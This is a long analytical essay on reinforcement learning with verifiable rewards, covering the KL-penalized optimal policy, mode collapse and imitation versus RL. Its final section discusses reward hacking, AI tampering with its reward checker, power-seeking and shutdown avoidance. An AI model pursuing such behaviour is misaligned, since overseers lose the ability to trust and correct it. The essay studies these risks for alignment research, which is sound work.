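A count of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Most of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a comment on a website, is irrelevant to any one task, while nearly all the information in a reward is about whether the model completed the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that this is why reinforcement learning can improve a model noticeably in as few as ten steps.

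The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful responses usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked much better than this kind of imitation when they trained a model to combine string functions. The density of the signal therefore can't be all that matters.

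The same few bits can also be useful many times. In the 20-step example, training raised the success rate on each step from 10% to 95%, a factor of 9.5, which corresponds to about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9.5). If all 20 steps use the same skill, the model has to learn this improvement only once, but its effect multiplies across the steps. The success rate on the whole problem rises from one in 10^20 to 36%, a factor that corresponds to 65 bits.

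Counted the same way, imitation still gets most of the credit. Suppose a random network gets each step right once in a million attempts. Pretraining then raises the success rate on the whole problem from one in 10^120 to one in 10^20, a gain of 332 bits, but the pretrained model would still almost never solve the problem. A stage that supplies a small share of the bits can therefore turn a model that fails into one that usually succeeds.

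*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also accepts much of the case for imitation. Its explanation works only if the starting model is already close to the desired behavior, because rewards provide too few bits to teach a language from scratch. It argues that this is why developers do so much mid-training. Ordinary web text contains few examples of how to do tasks such as operating software. Mid-training on suitable examples makes the first successes more common and leaves reinforcement learning with less to change.

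The information argument is good evidence that language models could not have learned most of what they know from RLVR. It does little to show that RLVR can't discover a strategy, because a strategy built from known skills may take very few bits to specify.

### Readable reasoning and human data

Another argument for imitation is that people can still read most of the reasoning that models write. RLVR usually doesn't reward or penalize the wording of this reasoning, so if reinforcement learning had thoroughly reshaped the model, the reasoning might have drifted into private abbreviations or apparently random tokens. It can be odd, but it still mostly resembles the human text the model learned from.

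This is reasonable evidence that training has not replaced the model's writing style. The sail-problem experiment supports the connection, because the model's writing degenerated only on the one problem it trained on, where training was most concentrated.

Readable text can express a new strategy. A mathematician can write an original proof in familiar words, and each step can look ordinary even when the choice of steps is unusual. The visible text also leaves out most of the model's internal computation. Developers sometimes reward readability too. For example, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained DeepSeek-R1, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed languages in its reasoning. Such a model's reasoning is readable partly because of the reward, so its readability can't be used to measure how little reinforcement learning did.

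Companies still pay for human data, including solutions written by experts. They would have less reason to if a program that checks answers could teach the same skills at a reasonable cost. However, the purchases show only that more examples are worth buying. Companies use some of those examples to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and broad figures for spending on "data" often include the tasks and checkers that reinforcement learning uses.

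### What companies' compute budgets show

The main reply to the case for imitation is that companies spend heavily on RLVR because it works. If more pretraining could produce the same improvement for much less money, they would presumably choose that instead.

Compute shares don't measure how much of a model's ability comes from each stage. Suppose a company uses 80% of its training compute for pretraining and 20% for reinforcement learning. If it has divided the compute well, an extra hour of either would add roughly the same benefit. But the first hours of pretraining taught the model far more than the last. If the part of the prediction error that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of what remains. At that point, reinforcement learning can easily be the better use of additional compute, even if most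 of the model's knowledge came from pretraining text.

Reinforcement learning also changes how much computation a model can use when it answers. In another essay, Ord argues that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and that the gain was smaller when the length of the reasoning stayed the same. Ord also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning.

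Even if Ord's estimate is right, it is unclear how much of the gain to credit to training. A base model allowed to think longer may only repeat itself or abandon a correct answer. If reinforcement learning teaches it to use the extra thinking well, some of the benefit of longer thinking is also due to reinforcement learning.

Progress sped up around the time companies adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September. An estimated turning point can easily be off by a few months, but the timing is only suggestive because companies were also improving their data and other methods.

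Text-prediction scores may also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model on the rewarded task while having little effect on many other tasks it learned in pretraining. Two models could therefore have similar perplexity on ordinary text even if one is far better at writing proofs, for example. This suggests that imitation doesn't account for all of a model's abilities, although fine-tuning, tools and longer thinking can also add abilities that perplexity doesn't capture.

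### New mathematics in late 2026

In the fall of 2026, AI systems produced mathematics that no human text contained. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Alpöge credits the discovery to work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

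The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

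In early October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

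A language model that proves an open problem can't have memorized the proof, because its training text didn't contain one. These results show that language models can do more than reproduce solutions people have already written. They are also much more impressive than the small gains in pass@k on competition problems, which came from smaller models and shorter training runs.

But they reflect everything that went into the work, including what the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics and the long time they could spend thinking. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician also worked with the model, and Lean could check each step. A new proof could come from a new kind of step that the model learned through reinforcement learning, or from steps the base model could already produce, combined in a way nobody had tried.

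A base model that failed on every one of OpenAI's problems might be only slightly less reliable at each step than a model that solved them, because errors compound over a long argument. If an argument takes 1,000 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it in about 37% of attempts.

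To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, a company would have to test the model as it was before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and computing budget. Outside researchers can't run this comparison because OpenAI has not released its model and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. The certification of the Riemann proof doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed either, because it concerns the proof and not how Anthropic trained the model.

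Lean would allow a more detailed comparison. A company could split a finished proof into lemmas, the smaller results used to prove the main one, and have both the base model and the trained model attempt each lemma many times. If the base model could prove nearly all of them, reinforcement learning would mostly have improved reliability, or the choice and order of the lemmas. The company could test choice and order separately by asking both models to plan the proof. Lemmas that the trained model could prove, but the base model could not in many thousands of attempts, would be better candidates for discovery.

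## Which picture does the theory of the optimal policy predict?

Outside researchers can't test frontier models before and after reinforcement learning, but they can calculate what perfectly successful training would produce. Without a KL penalty, the result is compatible with both sharpening and discovery. With a penalty, the best possible policy is a reweighted copy of the base model, whether that model is purely pretrained or fine-tuned. This resembles sharpening, but the reweighting can be strong enough that the trained model usually uses a strategy the base model would practically never use. With or without the penalty, a model shouldn't get worse at a training problem it could already solve, so real models that lose coverage on such problems fall short of the optimum.

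### Without a penalty, all correct policies tie

When the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no penalty, training maximizes the probability of a correct answer. Every policy that is always correct reaches the maximum value of 1.

In the earlier example, two correct methods find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. A policy is optimal if it always looks for the cycle, always squares 7, or mixes the two methods. A policy is also optimal if it always uses a correct method that the base model has never shown, such as applying Fermat's little theorem, by which 7^4 leaves remainder 1.

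Without a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model, infinitely many policies are optimal under a binary reward, and the objective doesn't favor any of them over the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this a degeneracy. Many recent training recipes drop the penalty, so for them the optimum doesn't determine whether the model will settle on one answer, keep the base model's variety or adopt a new strategy. That depends on where training starts and which path it takes.

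### With a penalty, the optimum reweights the base model

With a KL penalty of weight beta, training maximizes

J(q) = E_q[r] − beta × KL(q ‖ b)

Here q is the policy, b is the base model, r is the reward and E_q is the average over responses from q. To find the maximum, define the tilted distribution

t(y) = b(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) over all responses y, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

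r(y) = beta × [ln t(y) − ln b(y) + ln Z]

Substituting this into J(q) makes the terms with ln b(y) cancel, which leaves

J(q) = beta × [ln Z − KL(q ‖ t)]

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

For a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/beta), leaves the wrong ones alone, and then rescales everything. The odds of success therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/beta). The table applies this to the example:

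| Beta | Factor on the odds of success | Cycle method | Squaring method | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 35.9% | 17.9% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 50.7% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 65.6% | 32.8% | 1.5% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

The last row is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on being correct. It keeps the base model's odds among correct responses, so the cycle method stays twice as likely as the squaring method. In Bayesian terms, the base model is the prior and the filtered model is the posterior after learning that the answer is correct. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommended this view for language models early on and criticized plain reward maximization for leading to collapse.

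Dymetman proves that the filtered model is closer to the base model than any other always-correct policy. If the base model succeeds with probability p, an always-correct policy's divergence from the base model is −ln(p) plus its divergence from the filtered model. The second term is zero only for the filtered model, so only the filtered model reaches the minimum of −ln(p).

The penalty favors the filtered model only slightly over a policy that always uses the cycle method. In the example, the filtered model has a divergence of −ln(0.3), or 1.20 nats, and the cycle-only policy has a divergence of −ln(0.2), or 1.61 nats. At a beta of 0.001, the extra 0.41 nats lowers the cycle-only policy's score by 0.0004. If that policy were correct just 0.05 percentage points more often than the filtered model, it would score higher.

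### What the optimum predicts

At the penalized optimum, every correct response is at least as likely as it was in the base model, because its probability is multiplied by exp(1/beta) and divided by Z, which is an average of numbers that are at most exp(1/beta). The success rate and pass@k for every k therefore rise on any training problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always.

Real training runs contradict this prediction. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The optimal policy wouldn't show this drop with or without a penalty, since the unpenalized optimum would also have a 100% success rate on every problem the base model could solve. Adding a penalty should have helped, but it lowered pass@128.

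Entropy can fall without a run departing from the filtered model. In the example, it falls from 0.80 nats in the base model to 0.64 nats in the filtered model because the wrong method disappears. But the squaring method should rise from 10% to 33%, so a run in which it vanishes has departed from the filtered model.

Because the odds are preserved, the theory allows the model to solve new problems, but not to switch to a better method on problems that a more common method already solves. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time with a clumsy method and once in a million attempts with an elegant one. At the penalized optimum, the elegant method is still 10,000 times rarer. It becomes the main method only on problems where the clumsy one fails. For example, multiplying by 7 one step at a time works for 7^100, but not when the exponent is a trillion.

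The filtered model can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In the earlier example based on Wen and colleagues' theory, responses with flawed reasoning account for 0.08 of the average reward of 0.26. The filtered model always answers correctly in that example, but 31% of its responses (0.08/0.26) contain flawed reasoning. A verifier that checks only the answer can't lower that share at the optimum.

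### The price of a rare strategy

Reaching perfect accuracy requires a divergence of −ln(p) nats from the base model, where p is the base model's success rate. This is 4.6 nats if the base model succeeds 1% of the time, and 46 nats if it succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, as in the problem that needs 20 correct steps. The divergence grows slowly as p falls because it is logarithmic in p.

Paying this cost is worthwhile when beta times the cost is less than the reward of 1, or in other words when p is above about exp(−1/beta). Strategies much rarer than that stay rare even at the optimum:

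| Base model's success rate | Cost of perfect accuracy | Success at beta = 0.1 | Success at beta = 0.05 | Success at beta = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| One in 10^20 | 46 nats | 2 in 10^16 | 5 in 10^12 | 98.1% |

At a beta of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, the threshold is about 10^−434. The penalty for solving the 20-step problem every time would then be only 0.046 of reward. Going from one success in 10^20 attempts to near-certain success would count as discovery. The penalized optimum is a reweighted base model, as in the sharpening view, but reweighting by a factor of up to exp(1000) can make almost any behavior likely.

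DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which loosens the restriction further. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the factors would multiply, and the 26 periods in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would have the same effect as dividing beta by 26.

Even a penalty this small can keep the optimal policy from reliably producing some correct responses. A network with random parameters might give a particular 1,000-token proof a probability of 10^−5000. If that proof were the only correct response, producing it reliably would require a KL divergence of about 11,500 nats. The penalty would then be 11.5 units of reward, far more than the reward for a correct response. The penalty is rarely the obstacle for a pretrained model on a problem of ordinary difficulty.

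### How many samples does a first success take?

The formula for the optimal policy does not include the number of samples needed to find a correct response. With a beta of 0.02, the optimal policy solves the 20-step problem 98% of the time, but training only on that problem would almost certainly never produce a correct response.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this gap in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* using a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the reward is 1 or 0, and beta is small, the coefficient for that problem is about 1/p, the average number of attempts the base model needs to solve it once.

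They prove a lower bound for every algorithm in their framework, in which the algorithm can generate responses only by sampling from the base model or from policies in the same family. Unless it checks a sizable fraction of all possible responses, the number of responses it has to generate is at least proportional to the coverage coefficient or to a quantity that grows exponentially in 1/beta, whichever is smaller. (The bound also requires a model with enough features.)

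The proof uses a case with one correct response, which the base model rarely gives and the algorithm has to find. The algorithm can try parameter settings until one makes that response likely, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise it has to keep sampling from the base model until it draws the response.

Better exploration can reduce the number of answers that need checking. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that generates many responses, but the verifier checks only those that differ enough from earlier ones. The number of checks no longer depends on coverage, although the number of generated responses still does. This helps most when checking takes a lot of work, for example when a person does it, but in RLVR, generating a long response usually takes much more compute than checking its answer.

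Exploring one step at a time helps more. Under an additional assumption about what the model can represent, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. The difference can be large. In the earlier 20-step case, a program that checked each step reduced the number of attempts from 10^20 to about 200.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion about policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. They assume that each problem has one correct response and that training changes only the last layer of the model. If the base model gives the correct response with probability alpha, the number of rewards needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/alpha. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A reward after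 every token removes this exponential growth. In their simulation, correct responses that started with a probability near zero stayed near zero when only the final answer earned a reward, but became more likely when each token earned one.

These are worst-case results, and Foster and colleagues' proof uses a single prompt. The results don't rule out learning from partial credit or from easier problems that use the same skills, but they explain why Sun, Cao and colleagues needed that kind of help on the Manufactoria puzzles.

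### Why trained models miss the filtered model

Even when successes are common, a trained model may be unable to represent the filtered model. The filtered model's probability for a first token is the base model's probability multiplied by the chance that a response starting with that token is correct, then rescaled. To match this exactly, the trained model would have to compute that chance for each first token before writing anything, which on a hard problem can be almost as difficult as solving it.

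Dymetman illustrates the consequences with an example that has only 27 possible responses, namely all sequences of three tokens that are each 0, 1 or 2. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, as in nine of the 27. The base model takes all earlier tokens into account and is correct about 35% of the time. The policy in training is more limited, because its third token can depend only on the second, so it can't remember the first token as the filtered model does. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, without sampling, and trained for 8,000 steps at each value of beta:

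| Beta | Most common responses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread | 2.52 nats |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 nats |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 nats |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 nats |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct responses other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy almost never produces those six when beta is 0.1 or less. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight base models.

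Dymetman explains that the collapse happens because any model that writes token by token can easily memorize one correct response, while matching the base model's probabilities across all correct responses is much harder. When beta is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs any loss of variety. Policies of the same limited kind can get closer to the filtered model, but the closest, by one standard measure, is correct only 39% of the time.

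The limited model class explains only part of this collapse. A policy in this class can always be correct while using three responses, for example by choosing any first token and copying it twice. Dividing the probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions diverges less from the base model than putting it all on 000, so it scores higher at every beta. The limitation forces a fully accurate policy to drop from nine responses to three, but the further drop to one must come from how gradient ascent proceeds.

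Dymetman's own check supports this. When beta was small, a policy that can represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed to a single answer, because the early push toward correct responses was so strong. Starting from a solution found with a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that minimizing the same kind of divergence keeps both groups of responses in a different simplified model, which has two groups and can represent its target. Large language models are far more flexible than Dymetman's limited policy, so the path of training may matter more for them than limits on what they can represent.

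#### The path of training

The earlier example with two correct methods showed how a plain policy gradient widens an existing lead. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) call the resulting collapse onto one method inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their proof concerns how the policy changes during training. It doesn't show that the optimal policy must collapse, because a policy that mixes both methods scores just as high.

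Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, seem to claim the opposite. They argue that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends toward the correct policy closest to the base model, because it learns from responses the model already gives. In their experiments, reinforcement learning changed the model less than fine-tuning on other people's solutions did, and it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

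One of their tests suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reach the closest policy. A small network had to classify images of digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers calculated which always-correct answers would stay closest to the starting network (the filtered model for this task) and trained a copy to imitate them. That copy forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In this experiment, forgetting closely tracked divergence from the starting network, so reinforcement learning had probably moved the network further than necessary. Reinforcement learning can stay closer to the base model than imitation usually does and still lose some correct methods.

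Training can also move a model away from a good strategy before the model has learned to carry it out. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that training reinforces a step if responses that include it succeed more often than responses that don't. Suppose a model is trained on multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Setting up an equation is the right first step, but the model usually makes a mistake afterward and succeeds only 5% of the time. Training then makes the model set up the equation less often, even though doing so would eventually have led to a perfect score.

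When every correct step improves the chance of success, Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth. However, their procedure keeps sampling before each update until it finds a correct response, and the number of updates doesn't include the failed attempts.

#### A different penalty from the intended one

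Some training programs don't optimize the penalized objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual way of including the KL penalty gives biased gradients. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unbiased gradients performed better, both on the kind of task used in training and on others.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that one common estimate leads to a different optimum:

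beta × b(y) / (L − r(y))

L is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is always greater than the highest reward. This optimum also preserves the base model's odds among correct responses and never lowers the success rate on a solvable training problem. But it has no threshold for rare strategies, because wrong responses have a total probability below beta. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds more than 90% of the time, even if the base model succeeds only once in 10^20 attempts. The prediction that the odds are preserved is therefore more robust than the prediction of a threshold.

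#### Training toward the filtered model directly

If coverage falls because the policy fails to reach the filtered model, training directly toward that model should preserve more coverage. The ordinary penalized objective can't do this because it would have to use the policy's divergence from the filtered model. That divergence is infinite, since the policy always gives wrong responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none.

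Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use other measures of divergence, which stay finite and let them put more weight on either accuracy or covering all the filtered model's responses. On a Lean theorem-proving benchmark, their method had better coverage than every earlier method they compared it with. This supports the view that RLVR doesn't have to lose as much coverage as it usually does.

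### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the objective. They argue that under common settings even perfect optimization would produce a policy that concentrates on one kind of answer, so better training algorithms can't prevent it.

They start from the same tilted distribution as Dymetman and give two reasons. First, small differences in reward have enormous effects. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at a beta of 0.001 the optimal policy makes it about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Second, when rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds, so a correct response that started out rare stays rare compared with the common correct ones, even if beta is lowered.

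The disagreement about equal rewards comes from different definitions of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. Dymetman compares the policy with the base model. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution 9.9% of the time, another 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The filtered model gives the two solutions 99% and 1% of the time. By GX-Chen and colleagues' definition it has collapsed, because one solution dominates. Yet the rare solution is ten times as common as in the base model, so someone drawing many samples would find it sooner.

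For the dispute over RLVR, the relevant comparison is with the base model, because the puzzle is why trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than their base models. Equal rewards at the optimum can't explain this. That is consistent with a simulation in Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, which had 100 possible actions and two separate groups of equally rewarded ones. GRPO kept both groups whenever there was a KL penalty. The paper attributes the narrowing seen in reinforcement learning to optimization, and contrasts it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. In self-distillation, even the optimal policy can favor solutions that resemble the ones shown.

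The argument about unequal rewards applies whenever developers add other terms to the reward. Suppose a bonus for brevity gives one correct solution 0.01 more than another. At a beta of 0.001, the ratio of the shorter solution's probability to the longer one's is about 22,000 times higher under the optimal policy than in the base model. Partial credit and style rewards can have the same effect. In such cases collapse is optimal, and a correct method that earns slightly less reward can become rarer than it was before training.

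GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a small bonus to correct responses that the base model rarely gives. In the example with 9.9% and 0.1%, a bonus of beta × ln(99), or 0.0046 at a beta of 0.001, makes the two solutions equally likely at the optimum. They report more diversity without lower quality in language models and in models that design molecules. But the exact optimum would give the same probability to every response that reaches the right answer, and almost all of those are long strings of gibberish followed by that answer. The method can still work because training only compares responses the model samples, so here too the result depends on the path training takes as much as on the optimum.

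### Problems outside the training set

These optima are defined separately for each training prompt. The objective includes no reward or penalty for any other prompt, so all responses to other prompts are equally good under it. A policy that matched the filtered model on every training problem and wrote nonsense everywhere else would be just as optimal as one that had learned mathematics.

Most of the evidence on RLVR comes from problems the model did not train on. The theory doesn't predict the fall in pass@256 on Yue and colleagues' held-out problems or the rise in held-out accuracy, because both depend on how updates for one problem change the model's responses to another. The held-out fall therefore doesn't contradict what the theory says about the optimal policy, unlike the fall on their training problems.

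Predicting performance on new problems requires assumptions about the model itself. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that one setting of the last layer can solve every problem by a clear margin. They prove that policy gradient training then also improves performance on new problems, if the base model already answers them correctly at a reasonable rate. On problems the base model rarely answers correctly, training on final-answer rewards may take exponentially long to help, so the average error on new problems can level off.

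This agrees with the sharpening view, but the assumptions leave out some ways a real network could learn, because they keep the model's internal features fixed. The exponential scaling also describes the worst case. Yuan and colleagues' string experiment had a more favorable result, in which training on combinations of two functions also helped with longer combinations. The longer problems shared a skill with the training problems, and the objective had no term that rewarded solving them.

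## What does the evidence mean for arguments from the limit of optimization?

Some arguments about AI risk assume that training pushes a policy toward the optimum. They show that the optimal policy has some property, such as pursuing reward for its own sake or gaining power, and conclude that strongly trained systems will have it too. RLVR is a useful test of this reasoning because researchers can compare a model with the theoretical optimum both before and after training. The results suggest that limit arguments are fairly good for identifying which behavior a reward favors, but poor for predicting whether a particular model will acquire it.

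### Two arguments from the optimum

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations. Suppose a computer checks the agent's proofs and sends it a 1 for each valid one. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses equally well. The first is that its goal is to write valid proofs, and the second is that its goal is to receive a 1. If the agent tampers with the computer and gets a 1 without a proof, that result still fits the second hypothesis. No observation can refute that hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take control of its own reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would, under the paper's assumptions, outcompete people for resources such as energy.

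*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of three rooms, and it stays in its final state forever. If the four final states have different rewards, and every way of assigning those rewards to the states is equally likely, shutdown is the best state a quarter of the time, so the optimal policy avoids it three quarters of the time. With 99 rooms, the optimal policy avoids shutdown 99% of the time.

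Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complex environments. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize, because researchers keep improving policies toward optimality. They also note that they count all ways of assigning reward equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones.

Ordinary RLVR differs from both settings. The model normally doesn't observe its reward, because the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the parameters after the response ends. A mathematics problem also ends with the answer, so keeping options open for later brings no reward. Long tasks that involve tool use are closer to what these papers describe.

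### Does training reach the optimum?

Training can come close to the highest possible reward on a narrow task, but it may stop far short on broader sets of problems. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on copies of one problem, its accuracy on that problem leveled off near 100%. In Yue and colleagues' run on a broader set, accuracy on the training problems was 42.5% after about 29 passes through them.

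Training also can't reinforce behavior that the model never tries. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is why theorems about convergence to an optimal policy have little relevance to real systems. Value iteration, one method these theorems cover, passes the value of a rewarding state back to every state that leads to it. If drugs on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an agent trained this way would eventually travel there to take them. Real agents don't explore every action, so they may never learn about such rewards.

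The RLVR evidence supports this objection. Suppose a model would tamper with its verifier once in a billion rollouts. A run of 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one example. Even if tampering were optimal, the run would almost certainly never reinforce it. But the experiments on new abilities show that easier tasks and partial credit can lead a model to behavior it would never have found directly. Rewarding small acts of tampering could lead to larger acts in the same way.

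### Do all optimal policies have the property?

Without a KL penalty, every policy that always earns the reward is optimal. An argument from the limit of optimization therefore works only if all of these policies have the predicted property, or if something about training favors the ones that have it.

Sometimes every policy that earns full reward has the trait that the limit argument predicts. Suppose a faulty test passes a program only if it reports that 7^100 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. The correct remainder is 1, so a correct program fails, and every policy that earns full reward on this task has to give the wrong answer. In this case, the limit argument is correct about which behavior full reward requires.

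Claims about motives are harder to support because many motives can produce the same behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes some AIs that pursue reward and others that pursue being selected for deployment, even if that means earning less reward. Both could earn the same reward in training as a model that just tries to do the task. Turner makes a similar point with an agent that earns reward only by reaching a goal. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

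The usual reward of 1 or 0 also limits how much a model can gain from reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the task or its checker). Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 95% of the time, hacks it 1% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.96, so a hack has an advantage of only +0.04. If the model never solves the problem honestly but still hacks it 1% of the time, a hack has an advantage of +0.99. Training therefore favors hacking mainly on tasks that the model can't do, although shared parameters can spread hacking to tasks it can do.

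With a KL penalty, the optimum is unique but depends on the base model. If the base model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, the filtered model hacks it about 1% of the time. If the base model instead solves it honestly 0.1% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, the filtered model hacks it 91% of the time. The same theorem and reward therefore lead to opposite forecasts for different base models.

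### Does the behavior carry over to new situations?

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, a policy specifies what to do in every state. RLVR optimizes a model only on its training prompts, and the objective doesn't determine what the model does elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in training, but lead to different behavior if someone moves the coin.

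Some reward hacking does carry over to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a number puzzle that the models could either solve or exploit. Models that had learned to exploit it also produced more exploit-like solutions on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged which solutions were hacks. Still, the result shows that training can affect behavior well beyond the prompts that earned reward.

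### Is reward what a trained model pursues?

Turner's 2022 essay argues that reward is best understood as something that changes a model, and that the model need not come to pursue it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each update strengthens the computations the robot was using at the time, which were for finding trash and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so that knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it.

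Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce an agent that pursues reward because it selects for agents with high reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce people who care only about reproduction, and argues that an agent that already cares about putting trash away would avoid changing itself into one that cares about the button.

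The essay does allow for one direct path to reward-seeking. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, and those actions earn reward, training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when the agent starts as a pretrained language model.

In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner stands by the main claim but withdraws one argument for it. Turner had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the system had learned what reward was. But language models already have the concept from pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward without having to discover them. Turner adds that pretraining text often portrays clever AIs as pursuing reward, and a model that takes itself to be a clever AI may do the same.

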